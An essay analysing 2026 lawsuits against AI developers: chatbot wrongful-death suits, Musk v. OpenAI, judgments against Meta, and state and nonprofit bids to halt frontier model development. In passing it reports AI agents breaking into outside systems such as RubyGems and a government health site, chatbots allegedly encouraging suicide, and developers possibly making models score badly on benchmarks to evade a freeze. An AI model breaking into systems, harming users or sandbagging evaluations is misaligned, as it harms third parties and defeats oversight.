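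OpenAI has won cases at several of these stages. A federal judge dismissed a trade-secret suit by Elon Musk's company xAI because even its rewritten complaint didn't plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). Appeals can also leave the main question open. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code. It ruled that the programmers hadn't given the trial court enough notice of their theory about AI inputs (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*).

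### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the judge let Garcia's claims over defective design and missing warnings go ahead.

Part of the dispute was about product liability law, which can make a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful. This law traditionally applies to products, not services. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether a chatbot is a product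 as still open. Both accounts can be right, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling let Garcia continue, but the company could still contest the point later with evidence.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but National Law Review reports that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. If another court held that they were, families would find it much harder to win damages for what a chatbot told someone, though claims about the product's design, such as its lack of age checks, might survive.

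The case settled before the court could decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The settlement binds only those who agreed to it, and because no appeals court reviewed the 2025 ruling, no other judge has to follow it. Over time, settlements can also skew precedent in developers' favour, because a developer facing dozens of suits can settle those it expects to lose and take those it expects to win to an appeals court.

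### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he asked the court to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and remove both men. If he had won both requests, a judge would have replaced the leadership of one of the most advanced AI developers, which no regulator has come close to doing.

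The result depended on whether Musk had sued in time. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California allows three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he hadn't known of the breach until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to rule before trial that Musk had sued too late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

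The jury heard three weeks of evidence about events from OpenAI's founding to Altman's brief removal in 2023. On 18 May 2026, it took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and it answered only the first question on the verdict form. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she adopted its finding and dismissed the claims the same day.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called this a substantive decision, while Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Savitt has a point, since Musk can't bring these claims again unless his appeal succeeds. But the court ruled on what Musk knew and when, not on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, so the decision would probably not prevent a state attorney general from raising that question.

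Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge suggested that he would struggle because whether he had sued within the time limit was a question of fact, Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. If Musk did win the appeal, he would probably get another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

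Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the judge also repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety, and wouldn't let the lawyers respond when jurors asked about it. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". Her restrictions were reasonable because Musk's claims concerned a charity's money and purpose. Even an independent and powerful court can have no occasion to consider frontier risk if the claims before it are about something else.

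### Raine v. OpenAI and the related suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They claim that ChatGPT became his confidant and that OpenAI had technology that could have stopped the dangerous conversations but chose not to use it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, the company already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

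Other families also sued, and a California judge granted a request to coordinate the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12 in the first group. By 1 December 2026, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge settle shared questions of law and evidence, but each family still has to prove its own case. None of the suits appears to have reached a verdict. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

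OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. Even if a court agreed, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, because negligence law covers services too. National Law Review therefore seems to go too far in saying that this argument would decide the cases. To win on negligence, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, not just that ChatGPT had a defect. In four of the early suits, they try to make this easier by arguing that OpenAI broke a criminal law against encouraging suicide. If a court accepted that, they could use the violation itself as evidence of carelessness.

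Even a clear win for a family would leave OpenAI free to dispute causation in the next case. OpenAI will probably argue that many of these people were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Whether ChatGPT caused the harm may differ from person to person, so 33 suits could produce several different results without any general ruling on whether the chatbot was safe.

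One set of events can also lead to two cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out the second case, but he refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) explains that he saw whether ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to harm himself and whether it had encouraged him to harm someone else as separate questions. He ruled only on whether both cases could continue, not on whether OpenAI was to blame.

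The suits closest to frontier risk involve victims who weren't using the chatbot themselves. Seven suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of failing to report the shooter to the authorities after it had flagged her account for planning gun violence (Michigan Public (2026)). If courts decided that developers owe such a duty to strangers, it could also apply when a user asks for help with a biological weapon. But the courts would be judging how OpenAI handled a warning about one user, not whether it should have released the model.

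### Documents, product changes and insurance

A lawsuit can make a company hand over private records and force its executives to testify, even if the plaintiff loses. Musk's trial put private emails, texts and diary entries on the public record. Former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley described concerns about Altman's truthfulness (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested may have been the most useful disclosure for frontier risk. The public learned of the delays through the trial even though the judge had excluded AI safety as a subject.

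Documents that companies publish voluntarily can also become evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026, claim that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. Their lawyers rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. Users can't override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice carries less weight. The lawyers argue that this shows OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI hadn't yet answered in court when the suit was reported.

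It is harder to show that suits change products. Several changes came soon after a suit, but the evidence for a causal link varies.

| Change | What came before it | Evidence that a suit caused it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a post on helping people in distress | The Raines sued the same day | Timing only |
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model critics found too agreeable, from the ChatGPT app in February 2026 | A court had just begun to coordinate the suits over ChatGPT | Timing only |
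| OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with more safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026 | Florida had sued in June, and dozens of families had sued before or since | Timing only |
| A judge told Meta to restrict its AI chatbots for children in New Mexico | The state had sued over harm to children | The judge ordered it in that case |

OpenAI might have made the first three changes anyway, because it also faced bad publicity and questions from legislators. Still, dozens of wrongful death suits very likely had some effect on a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The suits raise *R*, the loss of reputation, whether or not they succeed, and they give the company's lawyers a reason to side with its safety staff.

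Insurance could make developers pay now for the risk of future suits. An insurer that expects more claims can raise the premium, refuse to cover some risks, or require safeguards. Developers generally don't publish their premiums, so outsiders can't tell whether the suits over ChatGPT have raised them. Large companies can cover many losses themselves, and an insurer has little influence over a company that doesn't need it.

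### The cases against Meta

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a grieving family to win its case. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public about their products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to Newsroom America, that approach has won $942 million.

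New Mexico won a total of $942 million from Meta on two kinds of claim in a state court in Santa Fe. On 24 March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million, about 40% of the total, under consumer protection law for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms for children (KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026)). In August a judge sitting without a jury added $567 million because Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

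The order that came with the second award is more relevant to AI than the money. According to Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, Meta must limit teenagers to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, and keep notifications off at night. The judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* adds that Meta must prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexual exchanges with its AI chatbots. The order lasts five years, and Meta must report on its compliance twice a year. The order passes most of the six tests, but it doesn't cover frontier risk, and an appeals court could still overturn it.

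New Mexico won a much larger sum in a separate privacy case in October 2026, when another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found more than 43 million violations. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) reports that the judge thought state law warranted more than $219 billion, about $5,000 per violation, but reduced the amount. How a court counts violations can therefore affect the total far more than the penalty for each one. At the $2,500 per violation that California seeks from OpenAI, 43 million violations would cost more than $107 billion.

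Appeals can delay the effect of such judgments for years. Meta doesn't have to pay the $25 billion while it appeals (IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*). A judge in Washington state also suspended an order about political advertising while Meta asked the US Supreme Court to review the underlying law (Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*). New Mexico filed its privacy case in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the case took five years to reach a penalty. A frontier developer could replace its models several times in that period.

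Other courts have reached mixed results. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) explains that she distinguished between harm caused by a platform's design and harm caused by its content, which the First Amendment and a federal statute known as Section 230 can protect. But a California appeals court later refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta and other platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, so New Mexico's success with public nuisance may be hard to repeat elsewhere.

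Meta also agreed in August to a multistate settlement, which Business Today puts at $17.1 billion, less than 1% of Meta's market value of nearly $2 trillion. The threat of more trials probably helped the states get that much, so the cases mattered well beyond New Mexico even though no appeals court had approved the legal theory.

A state that sues OpenAI for deception doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It mainly has to show that the company told the public its product was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. Iowa has added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Deception claims may work well against a company that exaggerates its safeguards, but they work less well against one that admits the danger. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that advanced AI may pose existential risks, so a state would struggle to argue that the company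 had hidden them. Consumer protection law therefore encourages developers to describe the risks honestly without preventing them from taking those risks.

### When the damage is larger than the defendant

Liability works best when the damage is small enough for the defendant to pay and clear enough for the victim to prove. A frontier AI catastrophe might meet neither condition. If criminals used a model to spread a virus, the victims would have to show which model they had used, that its developer had been careless, and that the attack would have failed without its help. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's records, and the defence would blame the criminals. Even if the victims won, the developer might be unable to pay for most of the damage.

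Defenders of liability reply that it is meant to influence developers before a catastrophe, and can do so. The carelessness that leads to a disaster may also cause many smaller accidents, for which victims can sue successfully. Suppose better containment would prevent an AI agent from carrying out a hundred minor break-ins at other companies as well as one attack on a power grid. Avoiding compensation to the victims of the minor break-ins might be enough to justify the cost of containment. Courts can also create this incentive without specifying the safeguard in advance.

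The reply is convincing where small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. It is weaker for biological weapons, because there might be no sign of the danger until a model helped someone build one. It also depends on the smaller cases reaching a judgment or a costly settlement soon enough to influence the next model, and the suits over ChatGPT show how slowly that can happen.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a modest accident reveals that the developer was risking a catastrophe too large to compensate. In the earlier example of a $10 trillion catastrophe and a developer worth $1.25 trillion, the developer could never pay the remaining $8.75 trillion. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, courts would have to award $8.75 billion in punitive damages for each accident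 to make the developer take that part of the risk into account.

Existing US law makes awards of that size unlikely. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million in damage, a court could normally add no more than about $90 million, or 1% of what the calculation requires. Legislatures could partly make up for this limit by requiring developers to carry far more insurance, since insurers would then have their own money at stake before anything went wrong. But insurers would still need to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and they would probably refuse to cover the largest losses without a government guarantee.

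## Lawsuits that ask a court to stop frontier development

Courts can forbid dangerous conduct in advance if someone shows that it is unlawful, instead of waiting to award damages that cover a fraction of a disaster. In 2026, Florida, eight other states and four nonprofits asked state courts to restrict the development of new models.

Anonymous plaintiffs made a similar request in 2023, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. They asked a federal court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products until the company met conditions that included setting up an independent council to approve the products' uses. OpenAI kept developing and releasing models, so no freeze took effect. The 2026 plaintiffs have better evidence, because AI agents have since broken into other organisations' systems.

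### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June in the circuit court of Highlands County. The complaint contains ten claims under state law (Florida Attorney General, 2026). Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Uthmeier asks for penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation and for permanent orders on children's data and on warnings about ChatGPT's risks, but he does not expressly ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

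OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July, arguing that it was a federal matter because one of Florida's claims relies on a federal law about collecting data from children under 13. Florida replied that it was suing only under its own law and accused OpenAI of trying to cause delay, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's brief cited three similar suits that federal judges had sent back to state courts. OpenAI cited them only to show that the judges hadn't made the companies pay the states' legal fees. The judge sent Florida's case back too, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on 10 September. The move to federal court and back took about ten weeks,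 and by then no court had considered whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a preliminary injunction, against OpenAI. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six orders the state wants. Among other things, OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of the risks each time they log in, and stop ChatGPT from using first-person language. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the limit on development would cover any AI model, not just frontier models, so OpenAI might need approval even for a small speech-recognition system.

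Much of Florida's evidence on development concerns agents that OpenAI failed to supervise. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the state cites a May attack on RubyGems, a service for software developers, which nobody traced to OpenAI until September. In June an agent got into an Australian government website that held private healthcare information. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a routine disclosure inbox. These delays support Florida's case more than the break-ins do, because they suggest OpenAI can't be relied on to notice when its safeguards fail.

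By mid-November the judge had not ruled on the motion, according to court records cited by Hindustan Times.

### The eight states and the nonprofits

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI around 14 October. The complaints cover both harm to ChatGPT's users and the danger from rogue agents, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Idaho, for example, says that OpenAI's recklessness has already caused deaths and now poses "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

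On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five developers. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which private parties can ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They want an immediate injunction (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*) and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors (Hayes, *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI*).

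| | Florida | The eight states | The nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
| Court | Highlands County Circuit Court | Each state's own courts | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Main legal basis | Consumer protection and public nuisance | Consumer protection | Unfair competition |
| What the developer couldn't do | Develop models without independent safeguards and approval | Develop self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values | Develop or deploy a model more capable than its current best |

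### Likely success

A preliminary injunction restrains a defendant before the plaintiff has proved the case, so the test for granting one is demanding. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court set out four requirements that plaintiffs in federal court must meet. The plaintiff must be likely to win at trial and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of interests must favour the plaintiff, and the order must serve the public interest.

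State courts have their own tests for granting an injunction before trial. Florida's is close to the federal one. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer before trial, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. A plaintiff with no real chance of winning can't get an injunction in either state.

Florida's consumer claims could support an order about warnings or age checks, since they concern what OpenAI told the public and how it treated children. They are a weaker basis for stopping training. The Florida statute covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering or providing goods and services. OpenAI could argue that it isn't yet offering a model that it is still training. Florida's best answer is that the complaint lists designing a product without adequate safety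 testing as an unfair practice, and that OpenAI trains models to sell them.

Public nuisance fits frontier risk better, because a nuisance can harm people who never used the product. But in June the Florida Attorney General described the nuisance mainly as self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline. The Hugging Face break-in hadn't happened yet, and nobody knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems. The state may have to amend its complaint before a judge will base an order on those events.

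The nonprofits argue that the developers violate California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofits still have to show that each company's conduct was unlawful or unfair.

The nonprofits' biggest difficulty may be SB 53, which regulates frontier developers but doesn't require them to get permission before building a model. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that judges can't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has decided to permit. But the court distinguished between permitting an activity and merely failing to ban it. The nonprofits can argue that SB 53 only regulates how developers disclose and manage risk,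 and doesn't give them a right to build whatever they like. A judge could reasonably accept that argument and still hesitate to order a freeze on development under a general law on business practices.

### Irreparable harm

Harm is irreparable if money paid later can't make up for it. Florida argues that it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm separately, because a statute expressly allows the state to seek injunctions when it enforces its police powers, meaning its general authority to protect the public. If the judge agrees, the state needs to show only a substantial likelihood of success. It would no longer have to prove the most speculative element of a suit about future catastrophe, and the ruling would depend entirely on whether consumer law covers model development at all.

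The nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they can't rely on that shortcut. Human extinction would be irreparable, and so would most of the damage from a pandemic. Anthropic's securities filing of 10 November, which the nonprofits cite, helps them show irreparable harm because the company warned in it that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

It is harder to show that the harm is likely to occur before trial. In *Winter* the Supreme Court said that a mere possibility of irreparable harm wasn't enough. Past break-ins are good evidence that agents will break into something again, but much weaker evidence of an imminent catastrophe. It would therefore be easier for a plaintiff to get an order restricting how OpenAI tests its agents than one stopping it from building a better model.

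The eight states have a related problem, since an injunction has to prevent future harm. Associated Press notes that all their allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a safer version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July incident. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

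### Weighing the costs of a freeze

Judge Richard Posner turned the weighing of harms into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a federal case that doesn't bind judges in Florida or California. On his approach, a judge should grant the injunction when

*w* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *C*

Here *w* is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, *H* is the irreparable harm the plaintiff will suffer without the order, and *C* is the irreparable harm the order will do to the defendant. Suppose the nonprofits have a one in five chance of winning and a freeze until trial would cost the developers $20 billion. (Both numbers are invented.) The freeze would be justified if it prevented more than $80 billion of expected harm. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the freeze would have to lower its probability by more than 0.8 percentage points.

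The formula shows why a plaintiff with an uncertain legal theory would emphasise the worst outcomes. It also shows why judges might distrust the result, because nobody can measure a change of 0.8 percentage points in the probability of something that has never happened. According to Hayes, Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but a judge would need to know how much of that risk an order against five companies would remove before trial, allowing for rivals that continued development.

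OpenAI had just stopped training its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, so an order would at first have burdened the company little and added little protection. OpenAI resumed training the next month without asking the court, which supports Florida's case for an order.

If the nonprofits won a preliminary injunction in California, they would normally have to post a bond, while the states may not have to. The bond compensates the defendants if the court later decides that they should not have been restrained. If a three-month freeze cost Anthropic 5% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would lose about $850 million. The judge could set a much lower amount, but the four advocacy groups could hardly guarantee anything on that scale. Florida judges can excuse the state from posting a bond.

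The public interest includes the interests of people who would benefit from better models, such as patients or companies that use AI to find flaws in their own software, and of everyone exposed to the risks. Politicians disagree about how to balance these interests. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, while Florida's Republican leaders want tighter control. An executive order can't cancel a state's consumer law by itself, but a judge might still take it as a sign that the question belongs to national politics.

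### The companies' own warnings

The plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders at length. In its motion, Florida writes that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Ulysses, whose crew bound him so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state calls the motion a "rare request" for an order that the defendants have publicly endorsed. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier also challenged Altman to join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

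Courts generally let a plaintiff use an opposing party's own statements as evidence. OpenAI's statements help to show that it knew about the risks, so it would struggle to call a catastrophe unforeseeable. They are weaker evidence that building a new model is illegal. Five days before the motion, according to WPTV, Altman told the UN Security Council that AI companies shouldn't run excessive risks merely because the technology promises so much. He was speaking about the whole industry, and he could support a limit on every company without agreeing to one that applies only to OpenAI.

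The most damaging statement comes from Paul Christiano, whom Florida describes as OpenAI's newest board member. According to WPTV, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that he did not think OpenAI was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". Unlike Altman's speech, this statement is about OpenAI in particular. Christiano also has access to the company's information and a duty to oversee it.

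OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry". This is no defence to Florida's claims, because a defendant can't normally excuse unlawful conduct by pointing out that its rivals do the same. The reply is more relevant to the balance of interests, since if OpenAI alone had to stop, it would lose customers and the public would gain less safety than from a general rule. The nonprofits partly avoid this objection by suing five developers, though they left out the Chinese ones.

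Using developers' warnings as evidence may also make such warnings rarer. If executives' admissions of danger helped a plaintiff shut down a developer's research, the developer's lawyers would advise them to say less, even though candour protects the company against claims of deception. Regulators and the public would then lose one of their few sources of information about what the companies expect.

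### Can the nonprofits sue at all?

Before a judge considers any of this, the nonprofits have to show standing, meaning that the defendants' conduct has injured them in a way the law recognises. Since 2004, private plaintiffs in California can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A general fear of catastrophe, which everyone could share, isn't enough.

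The nonprofits say they have lost resources by moving money and staff from planned projects to deal with what they call "near-daily crises" caused by the companies' models. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy on doctors' referrals, and the court held that diverting paid staff time could count as an economic loss. The organisation had to be responding to a threat to its mission, and it couldn't count time spent preparing the lawsuit.

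The theory may work better for some nonprofits than for others. The Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so moving staff from that work to rogue agents would be a good example of diversion. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn about advanced AI, so the developers will probably argue that it was only doing its normal job. The developers can also demand evidence for each defendant. The break-in at Hugging Face might link a nonprofit's spending to OpenAI, but it doesn't link a loss to Meta.

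Suing in state court helps the nonprofits. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't create standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. State courts don't have to follow that rule. If the developers moved the case to federal court, as OpenAI did with Florida's case, the judge might have to send it back for lack of standing.

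### What an order would bind

An injunction would bind the companies it names, along with their officers, their employees and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it. OpenAI couldn't avoid it by paying a contractor to train the model. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no power over him personally, according to Tom's Hardware. Even if he won that argument and was no longer a defendant, he couldn't lawfully direct OpenAI to disobey an order he knew about.

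An order against OpenAI would leave Anthropic free to continue, and a freeze on five American companies would leave DeepSeek and Alibaba free.

Florida's case is also harder because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. A court with power over a company can order it to stop doing something elsewhere, but OpenAI would argue that Florida wrote its consumer law to protect people in Florida, not to govern research in other states. An order limited to what OpenAI offers in Florida would be easier to defend. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California law that set living conditions for pigs whose meat was sold there, although farmers raised nearly all of the pigs in other states. By analogy, a Florida judge could forbid OpenAI to offer Floridians any model developed without independent approval. OpenAI could then either get the approval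 or leave the Florida market.

All three requests are hard to reconcile with the specificity test. Florida wants "independent third-party" approval but, going by press accounts of its motion, hasn't specified who would give it. If the judge let OpenAI choose, the company might pick evaluators it already pays or gives access to on its own terms. An approver appointed by the judge would have a power over OpenAI's research that no US regulator has. The judge would also need to specify which tests the models had to pass, or the approver would in effect write the rule.

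The states' condition is harder to meet because no accepted test can show that a model shares human values, and people disagree about which values those are. Applied literally, the condition would ban self-improving models altogether, though it would have no effect if the judge accepted OpenAI's assurances.

The nonprofits' freeze is less precise than it seems because it requires someone to compare models. A new model might be better than the old one at writing software but worse at biology. The judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable", perhaps using benchmarks on which the developer could deliberately make it score badly. The freeze would also preserve the current ranking among the five companies, since each company's limit would be its own best model. Meta, for example, could not catch up with OpenAI by building a model equivalent to one OpenAI already sells.

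### Disobedience, stay and appeal

A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. The judge can fine it and, in serious cases, jail the people responsible. In California the fines are small. Public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $6,000 every three seconds. Ordinary contempt carries up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act. A Florida judge has more freedom to set daily fines large enough to make OpenAI comply.

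*F* may therefore be close to zero in the earlier condition for keeping a costly rule, even when a court has issued the order. The prospect of jail is a stronger deterrent, because a company can't serve an executive's sentence. *R* would also be large, since a developer that openly defied a judge would alarm its investors and business customers and give legislators a strong reason to act. But the judge would depend on whistleblowers, monitors or the company's own reports to learn that secret training had continued.

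OpenAI could immediately appeal a temporary injunction in Florida, but the order would remain in force unless the trial judge or the appeals court stayed (suspended) it. In California, an order that forbids conduct normally remains in force during an appeal, but an order that requires action is stayed automatically. The developers would argue that an order to stop a training run already under way requires action. If they won, an appeal alone could let them continue the run for a year or more.

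The plaintiffs can also give up an order in a settlement. Florida may be less willing to do this than most states, because it and New Mexico were the only states to reject Meta's $18 billion settlement over child safety, according to Hindustan Times.

### Should courts decide this?

The argument for letting courts decide is partly that no federal agency could block a dangerous model. A judge is independent, can compel the company to produce documents and can hear its engineers testify under oath. Plaintiffs can also go to court without first persuading a majority of legislators.

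Critics doubt that judges can answer the technical questions. Judges decide cases about drugs and patents with help from expert witnesses, and they can appoint specialists to supervise an order. When a federal court approved the settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002, it set up a three-person technical committee with access to the company's source code. But the committee checked compliance with terms that Microsoft had accepted after more than four years of litigation. An expert who had to certify that a frontier model was safe would be working in a field where developers admit that their own tests are unreliable.

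The Supreme Court took the objection about competence seriously in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had asked a federal court to cap five power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court rejected the claim and noted that judges lack an agency's scientific, economic and technological resources. Frontier AI raises much the same problem. However, the court rejected the claim because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating emissions. No agency has the equivalent job for AI, so the case supports creating a regulator more than it supports leaving the developers alone. The case also concerned federal law, whereas all the 2026 plaintiffs rely on state law.

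The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are badly suited to polycentric problems, in which each part of the answer changes all the others, because courts hear only the parties to a dispute. A freeze on OpenAI would affect its rivals' incentives, the market for chips, the companies that depend on its models and perhaps the position of the United States towards China. Most of those affected would not be represented in a Highlands County courtroom. Nine states are suing OpenAI in their own courts over similar conduct, so judges could also issue conflicting orders, and OpenAI might have to follow the strictest one everywhere.

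Judges can grant emergency orders within days, but this is less of an advantage than it appears. Florida's suit was more than five months old in mid-November and had produced one ruling, on which court should hear it. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and scrapped the model's first planned successor. A judge who did act quickly would have to decide an extremely complicated question based on written statements and a short hearing.

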